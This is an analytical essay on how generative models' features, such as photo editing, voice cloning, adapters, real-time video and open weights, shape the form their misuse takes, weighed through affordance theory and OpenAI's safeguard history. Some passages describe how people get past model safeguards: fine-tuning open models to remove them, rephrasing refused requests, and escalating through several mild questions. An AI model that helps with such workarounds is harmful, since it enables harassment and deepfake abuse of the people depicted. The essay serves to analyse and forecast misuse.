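# How a generative model's specific capabilities shape the form its misuse takes

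## The features in question, and what counts as misuse

A generative model is a program that produces new text, pictures, sound or video after training on a large collection of existing examples. Many people use these models for work and amusement, and some use them to defraud, humiliate or deceive others. The models differ widely in what they let a user do. Some accept only written requests, some alter a photograph the user supplies, some imitate a particular person's voice, and some respond fast enough for a phone call. Developers deciding what to release, and regulators and police deciding what to prepare for, want to know whether they can predict the form of misuse from such features alone.

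Suppose two image products make equally realistic pictures, but one accepts only a written description while the other can also edit a photograph. With the text-only generator, a user can make a convincing picture of a flood that never happened, or of a president whose face was common in the training pictures. The user cannot make a picture of a neighbour, because no description, however long, picks out one private person's face. *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) notes that text-to-image models can turn even a very detailed description of an object into pictures of visibly different objects. *Multimodal Image Synthesis and Editing* (Zhan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) calls text "ambiguous and open to interpretation" and credits visual input with far tighter control. With the photo editor, the user needs only one snapshot of the neighbour. The abuses that come to mind are therefore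 quite different, even though the pictures are equally realistic.

### Feature, capability, affordance, outcome

The photo editor also helps separate four things that discussions of misuse tend to confuse. A *feature* is a technical property of a model or product. For example, the editor accepts uploaded photographs. A *capability* is what a model can produce with a good prompt, whether or not the product makes it available. The model behind the editor may be able to change a person's clothes or surroundings while keeping the face, and it would still have that capability if the company removed the upload button.

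An *affordance* is an action that a tool makes possible for a particular user in a particular setting. A man who has an image editor account in good standing and a colleague's holiday photograph on his phone can put that colleague into a scene that never took place. A stranger with no photograph of the colleague cannot do this with the same editor. The *outcome* is what then happens. The man may make the picture and send it to the colleague's employer, or he may use the editor to remove tourists from his own photographs instead.

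An evaluator who tests the model directly measures its capability, while a charity that counts complaints measures outcomes. Inferring one from the other requires some account of the affordances in between, and most of the disagreement about prediction is about those affordances.

### Making a picture out of noise

Most well-known image generators rest on a method called diffusion, and *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) notes that the same recipe serves for audio and video. It has two halves. In the forward half, the developer adds random noise to a real picture, step by step, until nothing of the picture remains. In the reverse half, a neural network removes the noise a little at a time. If $x_0$ is the picture, $\varepsilon$ is random noise and $\alpha_t$ is a number that falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step $t$ rises, the noisy picture at step $t$ is

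$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon .$$

To train the network, the program picks a picture and a step, mixes in the noise, and adjusts the network until its estimate of the noise is close to what was added. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly. The network receives a numerical encoding of the prompt along with the noisy picture, so the same starting noise can become a dog or a harbour depending on the prompt.

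Stable Diffusion, a widely used image model, works on a compressed version of the picture, which reduces the computation needed and helps make it possible to run the model on a home computer. *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) describes a newer family of techniques, flow matching, that reaches high quality in fewer steps. This makes output faster, which is important for live video.

### Editing a supplied picture

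*Instruction-based Image Editing* (Zang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the task by its input, a source picture and a written instruction, and its output, a changed picture. Developers do this in several ways.

The simplest editing method reuses the diffusion process. The program starts from the user's photograph with a moderate amount of noise added, rather than from pure noise, and removes the noise under the guidance of a new prompt. *Editing on the Generative Manifold* (Hu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes the amount of noise as the control on the strength of the edit. As the noise increases, the model has more freedom to depart from the original, and the person in the picture may stop looking like themselves.

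A mask gives finer control. The user marks a region, and the model regenerates only that region. One way to preserve the background is to replace everything outside the mask, at each denoising step, with the original picture at the matching level of noise. Visible seams around the edited region are a typical flaw. Users once had to draw masks with some care or use a separate program to estimate them. *DreamOmni3* (2025) describes a system in which a rough circle drawn on the picture is enough.

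Instruction-following editors don't need a mask. Developers train them on pairs of before-and-after images, each with a sentence describing the change. According to *ConserveEdit* (2026), an early system called InstructPix2Pix learned from synthetic examples of this kind, and a later dataset added human annotation and sequences of edits. Some recent editors build the picture one piece at a time instead of using diffusion, or combine the two approaches, and a user would have no reason to notice.

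Zang and colleagues' catalogue of ordinary edits includes changing the background while precisely preserving the subjects in front of it, altering a person's posture or action, and cutting out a subject while keeping their identity intact. It also lists watermark removal as a kind of image repair. A family photographer might want all of these edits, but most of them keep a recognisable person in the frame while changing something around or about that person, which a malicious edit of a real person also requires.

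### Teaching a model a new face

*Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further on a small set of examples to add or sharpen an ability. Ruiz and colleagues' DreamBooth method fine-tunes a model on a single subject, such as the user's dog. The user supplies three to five casual photographs of the dog and pairs them with a phrase made of a rare, nearly meaningless word and the ordinary noun "dog". Training ties the rare word to that particular dog, so the user can then include the word in any prompt to get the same dog in a new place or pose.

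Without a safeguard, this procedure makes every dog the model generates begin to look like the one in the photographs. Ruiz and colleagues prevent that by also training the model on pictures of ordinary dogs that it generated beforehand. The whole process took about five minutes on a single data-centre graphics chip. In their user study, raters judged DreamBooth's pictures more faithful to the subject in 68% of cases and those of a rival method, Textual Inversion, in 22%, with the rest undecided. The 30 test subjects were objects and pets, but the method also works on human faces.

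Fine-tuning in its original form produces a complete new copy of a large model, which is awkward to store and share. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, found a way round this for language models, and image and voice developers later adopted it. The large model stays frozen. For a given table of weights $W_0$, training adjusts only two thin tables, $A$ and $B$, and the output for an input $x$ becomes

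$$h = W_0x + BAx .$$

The saving comes from the shape of the tables. A square table with 12,288 rows holds about 151 million numbers, while the two thin ones, each four numbers wide, hold about 98,000 in total. "LoRA: Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models" reports that for GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, this cut the file for one adapted version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

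The resulting small file is an *adapter*, often called a LoRA after the paper. It does nothing without the large model, but anyone who has that model can load the adapter, swap it for another or pass it on. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) points to a growing number of ready-made adapters on the sharing sites Civitai and Hugging Face. People who could neither gather the photographs nor run the training can therefore download an adapter that someone else made.

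### Copying a face or voice without training

Later methods removed the training step for each new person. *Latent-Identity Tuning in Text-to-Image Personalization Models* (Garibi, Kamenetsky and colleagues, 2026) explains how this works for faces. A separate network, the encoder, turns one or a few reference pictures into a short list of numerical codes that represent the person's identity. The image model uses those codes, along with the text prompt, while it removes noise. Some of the codes correspond to particular parts of the face, such as the eyes or lips, and changing them can alter those features. The developer trains the encoder once, and after that the user only has to upload one or a few pictures of each new person.

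Voice systems followed a similar course. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (2023) presented VALL-E, which used a three-second recording to imitate a speaker who was not in its training data. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that anyone can download and that clones a voice from three seconds of audio.

Instant voice cloning appears to reproduce a speaker less closely than training an adapter on their speech. *Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial Turkish speech system that offers both methods, which allows a fairly direct comparison. An instant clone uses 3 to 30 seconds of reference audio, while a "professional" clone is an adapter trained on one to five minutes of speech. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, the instant clones scored 0.66 and the adapters 0.77. The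 test covered only four speakers, so the exact gap deserves little weight, but its direction fits the paper's other runs.

The cloning method that needs the least material about a person currently has the weakest safeguard. For an adapter, the voice's owner must read a random sentence aloud in the browser, and the system compares that reading with the uploaded recordings. For an instant clone, the user only has to state that the speaker has consented. Saygili and colleagues acknowledge this gap and plan to close it. A forecaster who looked only at the feature "voice cloning" would miss this difference between the methods.

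### Answering in real time

Ordinary video diffusion denoises all the frames of a clip together, so the first frame is not ready until the last one is. This works for a film clip but is too slow for a live conversation. Streaming systems produce frames or small chunks in order, each depending only on what came before, and *Matrix-Game 3.5* (2026) gives this as the way to cut the delay. The number of denoising steps also adds to the delay.

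*PersonaLive! Expressive Portrait Image Animation for Live Streaming* (Li, Pun and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that takes a still portrait and a live video of somebody else, and makes the portrait copy that person's expressions and head movements. It was designed for online influencers, who might want to appear as somebody else. Most earlier diffusion methods needed more than 20 steps. Li and colleagues observed that the first steps settle layout and motion while the later ones mostly refine texture and lighting, and they trained a version that needs four. It generates four frames at a time, about a sixth of a second of video at 25 frames a second, and runs 7 to 22 times faster than earlier diffusion-based systems. *Causal Forcing++* (2026), which covers interactive video in general, needs two steps per frame and halved the wait for the first frame compared with an earlier four-step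 method.

Speech is further along. The smaller Qwen3-TTS model delivers its first packet of audio in 97 milliseconds. That figure covers only the synthesis. In a real call, a person or another program still has to supply the words.

### Open weights and company services

A model's weights are the parameters that determine its output. With *open weights*, the developer publishes them, and anyone can run and alter the model without the developer. With a closed model, users send requests to the company's computers and receive the results. This difference in access changes the practical effect of every other feature. The company behind Alania-2 keeps its weights private, so it can require a live reading, label the audio as AI-generated and change its rules later. Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues (2026), in *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report*, released the weights of a voice-cloning model that runs in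 real time on a laptop or smartphone, so whoever runs it decides which checks apply.

Users can strip out the safeguards shipped with open weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable safeguards, and that open models spread quickly and irreversibly. Developers have tried "unlearning", a kind of training meant to make a model resist harmful modification. Fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse it, according to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a government-backed scientific review. The same update put open models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, and it is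 concerned with the highly motivated minority. Adapters make this somewhat less reassuring, because they let that minority share its work with everyone else.

### Misuse and its five parts

*Misuse* here means a person deliberately using a model to harm or deceive others. The definition excludes cases where a chatbot gives a wrong drug dose to someone who asked in good faith, or where an automated agent does damage nobody intended. It fits awkwardly when one person makes a fake photograph as a joke between friends and a stranger later posts it as genuine, because the stranger may do all the harm without having used a model.

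To say that a feature "leads to misuse" is too vague to check. The *form* of misuse has five parts, and a useful prediction commits itself on as many of them as it can:

- *Target:* the person wronged. Impersonation can have two, since a cloned voice wrongs both its owner and the relative who sends money.
- *Actor:* the person doing it, such as a former partner, a professional fraudster or a government office.
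- *Output:* what the model produces, whether an invented scene, an altered photograph, a voice message or a live video call.
- *Channel:* how the output reaches people.
- *Scale:* how many people the misuse affects, and how much one actor can produce.

Reasoning from the upload feature alone, a forecaster might fill in the five parts for the two image products like this.

| Part | Text-only generator | Photo editor |
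|---|---|---|
| Target | Public events and famous faces | Anyone whose photograph the user can get |
| Actor | Someone addressing an audience of strangers | Someone who knows the target, as well as strangers |
| Output | An invented scene | An altered picture of a real, identifiable person |
| Channel | Public posts | Private messages and group chats, as well as public posts |
| Scale | Few pictures, many viewers | Many pictures, often with one victim and few viewers each |

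These entries are guesses, and some deserve more confidence than others. The output row follows almost directly from the feature. The target row also depends on an assumption about which photographs people have available. The channel and scale rows depend on assumptions about people's motives and habits, which can't be learned by inspecting the software. It would not be surprising if a guess based on the feature were right about the picture but wrong about where it went.

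A *threat model* is a structured account of who might attack what, by which steps and with what result. A threat model for the photo editor might describe a person with a grudge who copies a colleague's profile picture, alters it and sends it to an employer who believes it is real. Writing out the steps helps a developer see which ones a safeguard would interrupt.

There are four competing views on how far anyone can predict misuse before it happens. In affordance theory, which began in the psychology of perception, misuse depends on the fit between a tool, a user and a setting, so no feature has a fixed abuse. Feature-by-feature forecasting assumes that a developer can list what a product newly allows and foresee the main abuses from that list. Under the capability-threshold approach, a developer gives priority to dangerous abilities that testers can measure, and commits to added safeguards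 once a model reaches a set level. The fourth view is that misuse depends on demand, because people with a motive and an established practice use whatever tool is cheapest and easiest to get, and a new feature mostly changes their costs.

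## The view that misuse depends on tool, user and setting together

The psychologist James Gibson coined the noun "affordance" in *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book on vision, because English had no word for something that belongs to both an animal and its surroundings. The affordances of an environment are what it offers the animal, "either for good or ill". One of his first examples is the ground, which supports an animal if it is roughly horizontal, flat, large enough and rigid enough. A physicist could measure these properties without knowing anything about animals, but how large or rigid is "enough" depends on the animal, so a pond's surface supports a water bug but not a person.

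Generative models fit this pattern fairly well. Researchers can score a cloned voice in a laboratory for its likeness to the speaker, as Saygili and colleagues did, but the score alone can't establish whether the clone is good enough to deceive anyone. A clone that fools a grandfather on a bad phone line may fail with a sister who talks to the real speaker every day.

Gibson also held that an affordance does not depend on what anyone wants. He was arguing against Kurt Koffka, a Gestalt psychologist, who thought that a postbox attracts a person only when that person has a letter to post. For Gibson, the postbox always affords posting letters to any letter-writer in a community with a postal service, and the need to post one only draws attention to it. On this view, the opportunity for misuse does not depend on the motive. If an office worker can use a photo editor to put a colleague into a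 compromising scene, he can do it whether he likes her or hates her, and he could do it before he thought of it. In principle, then, a forecaster could list the opportunities in advance without knowing who bears a grudge, which is a large part of the theory's appeal for forecasting.

Any list of what an object makes possible would be long. Gibson points out that a stone that serves as a missile can also be a paperweight, a bookend or a hammer, and that a knife can cut the person holding it. He also allows that the environment may offer many possibilities that no animal has yet used. On this view there is no separate class of abusive tools. A blackmailer and a wedding photographer may use the same edit, and only the person and the setting differ.

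Writers on AI safety use "affordances" to mean the tools and permissions that operators give an AI system, such as web access or a budget. In that sense the system acts, whereas in the sense used here a person acts and the model is part of the surroundings.

### What people notice

Gibson's affordances exist whether or not anyone sees them. Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist, brought the word into design in the 1980s and later regretted how designers used it. They would say they had "put an affordance" on a screen when they had drawn a button. Norman (1999) objected in *Affordance, Conventions and Design (Part 2)* that a person can touch any part of any screen within reach. Only some screens respond, and the drawn button shows the user where a touch will do something useful. Norman called the actions that a user believes possible *perceived affordances*, and admitted that he had meant these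 all along. A designer can change real and perceived affordances independently, and may have good reason to hide a real one.

Gaver (1991), in *Technology Affordances*, distinguishes affordances by whether they exist and whether something reveals them. A *perceptible* affordance exists and is revealed, while a *hidden* one exists without any sign. A *false* affordance is suggested but doesn't exist, as when a handle suggests pulling but the door is locked. Hidden affordances make misuse harder to forecast. If a company advertises its image editor for changing backgrounds, but the model can also change clothing, the abuse is possible from the day of release, yet it may stay rare until somebody posts an example. False affordances can be used to defraud would-be abusers, as when customers pay for an app that promises to undress people in photographs but does nothing.

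Gaver also described *sequential* affordances, where one action reveals the next. A person grasps a door handle, feels it give, turns it, and only then finds that the door will open. Likewise, a user learns from a harmless edit how much an image editor will change, and that suggests the next request. An evaluator who tests each request on its own would miss how one leads to the next.

Norman advised designers to find out what users perceive by watching them: "Don't speculate. Don't argue. Observe." He thought that three to five real people doing real activities were enough for most purposes, and that theory could not settle the matter, because much of what people do with a screen rests on conventions, which a community learns and gives up slowly. This method suits problems such as finding a scroll bar, but it is hard to apply to misuse. Nobody can ethically watch people decide whether to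 humiliate a colleague, and if one user in ten thousand would do it, observing five will almost certainly miss that user.

Later writers disagreed about how much of an affordance exists in the user's head. *Affordances*, Wood and Arpke-Wales's 2025 survey of the concept for criminologists, describes the *imagined affordances* that Peter Nagy and Gina Neff proposed in 2015. These are users' expectations about a technology, right or wrong, which shape how they approach it. TikTok's functions resemble those of other social networks, for example, but its users imagine it as a "feel good space". Mistaken expectations can also drive misuse. Someone who believes an app keeps no record of his requests may try things he otherwise wouldn't dare, even if the company logs every request.

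Hutchby (2001), in *Technologies, Texts and Affordances*, argued that artefacts constrain as well as enable what people do with them. He was writing against sociologists who treated a technology rather like a text, with no effects apart from the readings people give it, but he also wanted to avoid technological determinism, the view that a technology dictates what society does with it. On this view, an image generator that accepts only text prompts cannot produce a private stranger's face, however a community interprets the tool, though the community still decides which of the possible pictures are worth making. Bloomfield, Latham and Vurdubakis (2009), in *Bodies, Technologies and Action Possibilities*, replied that Hutchby still treats affordances as things that objects possess, whereas people's possibilities for action depend on their particular ways of living with an object.

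The separation of features, affordances and outcomes owes most to Evans, Pearce and colleagues (2017). Under their three tests, which Davis and Chouinard adopt in *Theorizing Affordances* (2016), an affordance must not be a feature, must not be an outcome, and must vary by degree. An upload button is a feature, and a colleague receiving a fake picture is an outcome; each is either there or not. The affordance is how easily a particular person can use the button to produce the picture, which can range from immediately to only after weeks of work.

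### Six verbs and three conditions

Jenny Davis, a sociologist, built a vocabulary for these degrees. According to The Society Pages, a sociology site, it began when a student asked how a wooden fence differs from a rope around the same property. Both keep people out, but the fence works like an order and the rope like a polite request. The first version had four verbs, and Davis and Chouinard expanded it to six. The verbs are shorthand for how hard a design pushes on its user.

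- *Request:* The design steers people towards one action and leaves others open, as a speed bump does with slow driving.
- *Demand:* One path seems unavoidable. Facebook's sign-up form would not proceed until the user picked a gender.
- *Encourage:* The design makes an action that the user may already want easier or more attractive than the alternatives. "Like" and "Share" buttons do this for people who want contact with others.
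- *Discourage:* The action is possible, but only with effort. Google's email service once kept its "unsend" function several clicks deep in a settings menu.
- *Refuse:* The action seems unavailable. Some cars will not lock while the engine is running and the key is inside.
- *Allow:* The action is available, and the design is indifferent to whether anyone takes it.

Requests and demands come from the tool. Encouragement, discouragement and refusal are the tool's responses to what the user wants to do, and "allow" applies in both cases.

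Which of these verbs applies to an object depends on three conditions. *Perception* is whether the user knows the function exists. *Dexterity* is whether the user has the physical and mental skill to work it. *Cultural and institutional legitimacy* is how far the people and institutions around the user support the act. A staircase that encourages a walker refuses a wheelchair user. The same car allows a licensed driver to drive and discourages or refuses an unlicensed one. Davis and Chouinard hold that all three conditions matter together and that none is enough alone.

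Two of their examples apply directly to misuse. An experienced thief can start a car without the key, so the design only discourages him from doing what it refuses to most people. Teenagers who skateboard treat stairs and kerbs as equipment, and teach each other to, although architects designed them for pedestrians. Legitimacy can therefore come from a very small group. Most people would condemn a fake nude picture of a colleague, but a private chat group in which several members have already made one may give a newcomer all the approval they need.

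Davis turned the framework into a book, *How Artifacts Afford*, in 2020. In an interview with Laddapong (2021), *Jenny L. Davis on her book, How Artifacts Afford*, she said that companies and governments could use it to plan systematically how their creations will work among diverse users. This claim about foresight is bolder than those Gibson or Gaver made.

### How criminologists took it up

Criminologists adopted affordance theory to explain how a tool contributes to violence without treating the tool as the cause. Wood and Arpke-Wales mention people who used Twitter's targeted advertising to abuse transgender users, a purpose its designers presumably did not intend. Researchers have also applied the theory to terrorism.

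The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus separated *affordance facts*, meaning what an object enables a person to do, from *affordance solicitations*, meaning the ways its affordances suggest or invite an action. Wood and Arpke-Wales illustrate this with a Phillips screwdriver. Its tip ordinarily suggests turning screws, but in a violent quarrel it may suggest a weapon, a use nobody designed it for. The tip can wound in both situations, but the action it suggests to the person holding it changes. Wood and Arpke-Wales treat facts as a backdrop of possibilities and solicitations as what actively encourages behaviour. The idea of solicitations restores, under a separate name, much of what Koffka believed about the postbox, because a solicitation changes with the need of the moment.

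Wood, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Inviting, Affording and Translating Harm*, turned the distinction into an account of violence. A technology *invites* a harmful act when its properties draw a user towards it, and *affords* the act when its properties make it possible. The user *translates* harm by taking up the invitation and carrying out the act. They distinguish four modes of translation, according to how the user's intention relates to the technology's design. They developed the account partly because they were dissatisfied with actor-network theory, a school of sociology that treats people and things as participants in one network. In their view, the theory makes it hard to distinguish a person's contribution to a violent event from a machine's.

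*Sharenting and social media properties* (2023) applies the scheme to parents who post stories and pictures of their children. Its researchers observed open Facebook groups of British parents from January to April 2022 and analysed documents that Meta had published about how it filters content. They classify the comment and share buttons as facilitating and the recommendation of particular posts as inviting. The classification is plausible, but the study looked only at Facebook, with no comparable group of parents on a service that recommends nothing, so it cannot show how many would have posted the same pictures anyway. Claims about solicitation often have this gap, because they compare behaviour with and without the solicitation, and the researcher has observed only the behaviour with it.

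The phrase "dark affordances" appeared in information-systems research in 2026 to describe capabilities of AI products that users exploit for harmful purposes. The same research proposed that chatbot companies track how a whole conversation develops, because several mild questions can get a user what one blunt question would not. It also proposed graded responses between full compliance and flat refusal. The first proposal fits Gaver's sequential affordances well. The label is less useful, because a capability alone is not yet an affordance, and Gibson's "for good or ill" already covered harmful affordances. Calling some affordances dark also suggests that a developer could find and remove them, but crime novelists and murderers ask the same questions about dead bodies and can get equally accurate answers.

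### One request, three tools

Suppose a man wants a fake nude picture of a woman at his office and has one photograph of her, from her social media page. Three tools run on the same underlying model: a copy installed on a home computer, a company's chatbot that refuses such requests, and a button that a social network places under every picture its users post. An evaluator testing raw capability would give all three the same score. In Davis's terms they differ, and they differ again between a determined user with technical skill and a casual one.

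| Tool | Skilled and determined user | Casual user |
|---|---|---|
| Model on a home computer | Allows | Discourages, or refuses if he lacks the hardware |
| Chatbot that turns the request down | Discourages | Refuses |
| Button under every posted picture | Allows | Requests and encourages |

When he runs a model at home, no company sees what he does, but he has to know that such models exist and have the skill and equipment to run one. Online forums help with the skill, and ready-made adapters remove some of the work. The forums also give his use legitimacy, since everybody there is doing something similar. Under Davis's framework, a forecaster would expect relatively few people to misuse models this way, each making many pictures that stay on a private disk or circulate in closed groups.

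The chatbot's refusal is a technical barrier, but it also shows the man that the company considers his request wrong, and he may wonder whether his account is at risk. A casual user will probably stop there, while a determined one will rephrase the request and, if that fails, look for another tool.

The button changes all three conditions. He will notice it because it sits under her photograph, and using it takes no skill. Its presence suggests that the company approves, and seeing other people's results makes the practice look normal. If the network posts the result as a public reply, the woman and her friends see it within minutes. In late 2025 the social network X attached a picture editor of this general kind, Grok, to its users' posts. A forecaster would expect this design to produce many casual abusers who each make a few pictures, target anyone who posts photographs, and publish the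 results where the target will find them.

This is the best argument for the theory. All three tools can edit a supplied photograph, so a forecast based only on that feature, or only on measured capability, would be the same for each. Yet the likely actor, channel and scale are quite different. However, the verbs in the table were easy to assign because this kind of abuse is already familiar. It is less clear whether anyone could have filled in the table as confidently beforehand.

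### What the theory forbids

A predictive theory has to rule something out. The claim that a model affords a certain abuse is right if the abuse happens, but it may still be right if the abuse never happens, because for Gibson and Gaver affordances exist even when nobody perceives or uses them. *'Affordance'* (Harwood and Hafezieh, 2017) describes an affordance as necessary for an action but sufficient only in the right situation. On that reading, the theory rules out only the acts it declares impossible.

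Those exclusions are useful. Before the first text-only generator went on sale, anyone could have predicted that it would not depict a private neighbour. But the exclusion applies only to the tool by itself, and an adapter removes it. Abusers also combine services. In South Korea's Nth Room case, the perpetrators of sexual abuse spread their activities over several platforms, partly to evade moderators. A reliable list of impossible abuses would have to take into account everything within the user's reach, and it would get shorter each time someone published a new model.

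Davis's verbs could rule out much more if analysts committed to one before knowing the outcome, but Davis and Chouinard offer no procedure for doing so. They describe the categories as porous, accept that a request can become a demand when a situation is read differently, and present the verbs as an analytic tool rather than as facts about the world. Suppose an analyst learns that the boys at one school have flooded a chat group with fake pictures. He can conclude that the app encouraged them. Had nothing happened, he could have concluded that the app merely allowed the pictures, that the boys did not notice the function, or that their friends would have disapproved. The theory's three conditions are sensible additions, but each also gives analysts another way to excuse a failed forecast.

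Affordance theory has done better than this elsewhere. Gaver reports experiments by William Warren on stairs. The work of climbing a staircase follows a U-shaped curve that depends on step height and the climber's leg length. Warren asked people to judge by eye how climbable different staircases were, and their judgments followed the curve very accurately. The prediction could have failed, because people might have judged the steps without regard to their own legs. Warren could make the prediction because he could measure step and leg in the same unit and had a measure of effort that did not depend on what people thought.

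Misuse has no standard measure of the user comparable to leg length in studies of stair climbing. An evaluator could reasonably measure the tool by the number of steps to a finished picture, the cost, or the share of abusive requests that succeed. Users' dexterity could be estimated by timing novices on a harmless task of the same difficulty, such as putting a consenting volunteer into a different scene. Legitimacy is much harder to measure, since the opinion that matters may be that of a few friends in a group chat. Nobody has put the tool's features, dexterity and legitimacy on a common scale, so there is no agreed threshold for saying that a tool "encourages" abuse.

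Affordance theory also does little to explain how a user chooses among the thousands of actions that a tool such as a photo editor makes possible. Some recent work on affordances adds a decision rule, in which people weigh their chance of carrying out an action against the value of its result. This would help with prediction, but the value of a result to the user is the user's motive. The predictive part of the theory would then come from the rival view that demand determines the form misuse takes.

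### How far the term stretches

Scholars still disagree about what an affordance is. Koutamanis (2025) lists several current definitions, which treat affordances as properties of the animal and its environment as a single system, as relations between the animal's abilities and the environment's features, or as opportunities for action at a given time under certain conditions. Malo and Prié (2024) warn that the concept may lose its scientific value because of this ambiguity, and Davis herself told Laddapong that its use across disciplines had made it less clear.

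The disagreement matters to a company about to release a model. If affordances belong to the tool, the company can list them itself before release. If they are relations between tool, user and setting, the list has to specify users and settings, most of which the company will never see. And if users' expectations count, as Nagy and Neff propose, a rumour can change the list overnight without any change to the software. People who agree that a product "affords harassment" may therefore disagree about whether the company could have known.

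Some harms also involve no use at all. Wood and Arpke-Wales give the examples of lead in water pipes and paint, which may make exposed children more prone to violence later, and of damage from discarded electronics. These harms don't depend on what the objects allow a person to do. Wood's *Mapping technology-harm relations* therefore lists harm translation as only one of six ways in which relations with technology can harm people. Generative models have similar effects. A woman who takes down her photographs because she has heard what image editors can do has lost something, although nobody has altered her pictures. A politician who dismisses a genuine recording as a fake has not used a model either. The theory doesn't cover these cases, but this is a limit rather than an error, because neither counts as misuse.

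The view's difficulty with scale is more serious, because scale is part of the form that misuse takes. As Wood and Arpke-Wales observe, a post does not spread across a social network because one person is pursuing a goal. The share button lets each user share separately. How far a fake picture travels depends on thousands of small decisions and on the network's ranking system, so it can't be worked out from what one user can do. The same problem arises with well-intentioned uses. A personal-safety app may let its owner record her movements without lowering her chance of being attacked.

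### Predictions it can yield

The theory works better for comparisons than for single forecasts. If a company moves an existing capability of its model from a written command to a visible button, Davis's framework implies that the number of abusers will rise, and that most of the newcomers will have little skill and little prior commitment. The determined minority should hardly change its behaviour. This prediction would be false if nearly all the people who abused the button had already been making such pictures with other tools. The button would then have made abuse more convenient for them and changed little else, as the demand view holds.

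Gaver's idea of hidden affordances implies that when a harmful use is possible but not obvious, abuse should climb after a widely seen demonstration, which may come months after release. A forecast based only on the feature would predict the rise at release. Both dates are usually public, so this is comparatively easy to test.

Refusals should deter casual abusers more than determined ones. After a company tightens its chatbot's restrictions, the total number of attempts at abuse should fall, but the remaining attempts should be more persistent and skilful, and some should move to models that people run at home. A disapproving message might also reduce abuse, even if the technical barrier stays the same, by making the abuse seem less acceptable. A company could test this by showing the message to a random half of the users whose requests it refuses and counting how many in each half try again.

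All of these tests need counts from before and after a change, broken down by what users had done previously. Outsiders can count complaints and the pictures that become public, but only the company that runs the product can see the failed attempts. Nobody can see them when the model runs on a home computer.

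## The view that misuse can be foreseen from the features a developer ships

Before release, a developer has no counts of abuse to study, but it does know everything the product does and which features are new. Some people think this is enough to predict the main abuses. On this view, if a model accepts photographs, some users will alter photographs of people they dislike, and if it copies a voice from a three-second recording, some users will impersonate the speaker. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), a document describing the model's tests and safeguards, states in a parenthesis that "risks can be viewed as downstream of capabilities".

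The view also has a moral side, because a company that could have foreseen an abuse will find it harder to blame the abuser alone. In 2022, Casper, Christoffersen and Yew argued in *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat* that companies should answer for all the foreseeable consequences of their systems, not only the uses they recommend.

### The ban on uploading faces

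OpenAI began a limited preview of its image model DALL·E 2 in April 2022. The model could create pictures from descriptions, edit supplied pictures, and make variations on them. OpenAI published a document on the model's risks at the same time. Fawzi's newsletter article *DALL·E 2*, from the same month, lists the document's six headings: explicit content; bias and representation; harassment, bullying and exploitation; disinformation and misinformation; economic effects; and copyright and trademarks.

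Fawzi's summary attributes the harassment risk to DALL·E 2's editing function. The model kept shadows, textures and reflections consistent, so an altered picture could be hard to tell from a real one, and editing took far less time and skill than in Photoshop. The textbook *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) similarly treats inpainting, in which the model regenerates part of a picture, as the function that most increases the danger of harassment and disinformation.

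According to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022), OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws before the release, and they advised it to start with trusted users only. About 400 people got access at first. OpenAI's content policy, which *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (2026) reproduces, told users not to upload pictures of people without their consent. Since that rule relied on users' honesty, OpenAI also made the system reject uploads containing a realistic face and attempts to create the likeness of a public figure, though the model itself could still alter faces.

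The ban lasted only a few months. In September 2022 OpenAI told users by email that they could now upload and edit faces, because it had built new ways to detect and respond to misuse. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI lets DALL-E users upload and edit people's faces* (2022) reports that the company cited, among its reasons, a reconstructive surgeon who had been using DALL·E to show patients what an operation might achieve, and filmmakers who wanted to edit scenes with people in them. The ban had therefore stopped legitimate users as well as abusers. Developers can tell from a list of features that an abuse is possible, but not how many people have a good reason to use the same feature.

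By then Stability AI had released a comparable model, Stable Diffusion, with open weights, which leaked a few days before the controlled release planned for 22 August. Casper and colleagues thought OpenAI's safeguards had worked well on its own product, and knew of no clear case of anyone using it to make particularly offensive pictures. But they objected that OpenAI had shown others what to build, and that its risk document barely mentioned copies. This is slightly unfair, because Vox quotes a passage in which OpenAI warned that the preview "could motivate various actors to increase their investment in related technologies and tactics". OpenAI had therefore foreseen the problem in general terms, but apart from keeping the weights and architecture private, its safeguards protected people only from users of its own service.

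### What OpenAI's later documents list

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) is a clear example of the method. OpenAI named three abilities of ChatGPT's new image generator as sources of new risk. The generator could transform one or more supplied images, produce images that could pass for photographs, and follow detailed instructions, including requests for legible text and diagrams. Without safeguards, OpenAI wrote, users might, for example, alter photographs in ways that hurt the people in them, or obtain schematics and instructions for making weapons. It said the risks came from these abilities "alone and in new combinations".

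OpenAI assessed these "marginal risks" relative to its own earlier models. The added risk was smaller relative to all the tools an abuser could get, because people had been able to edit photographs at home with Stable Diffusion since 2022. What a feature "newly allows" depends on which older tools the forecaster compares it with.

Some safeguards followed from the list. Because the generator could transform photographs, OpenAI blocked all edits to uploaded photographs of children. It identified them with a classifier that sorted uploads into realistic adults, realistic children, and pictures with no realistic person. In a test on nearly 4,000 images, the classifier caught 97% of the realistic children. About a fifth of the pictures it labelled as realistic children showed something else, because OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children. Users could edit photographs of adults,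 with extra protection against sexual deepfakes.

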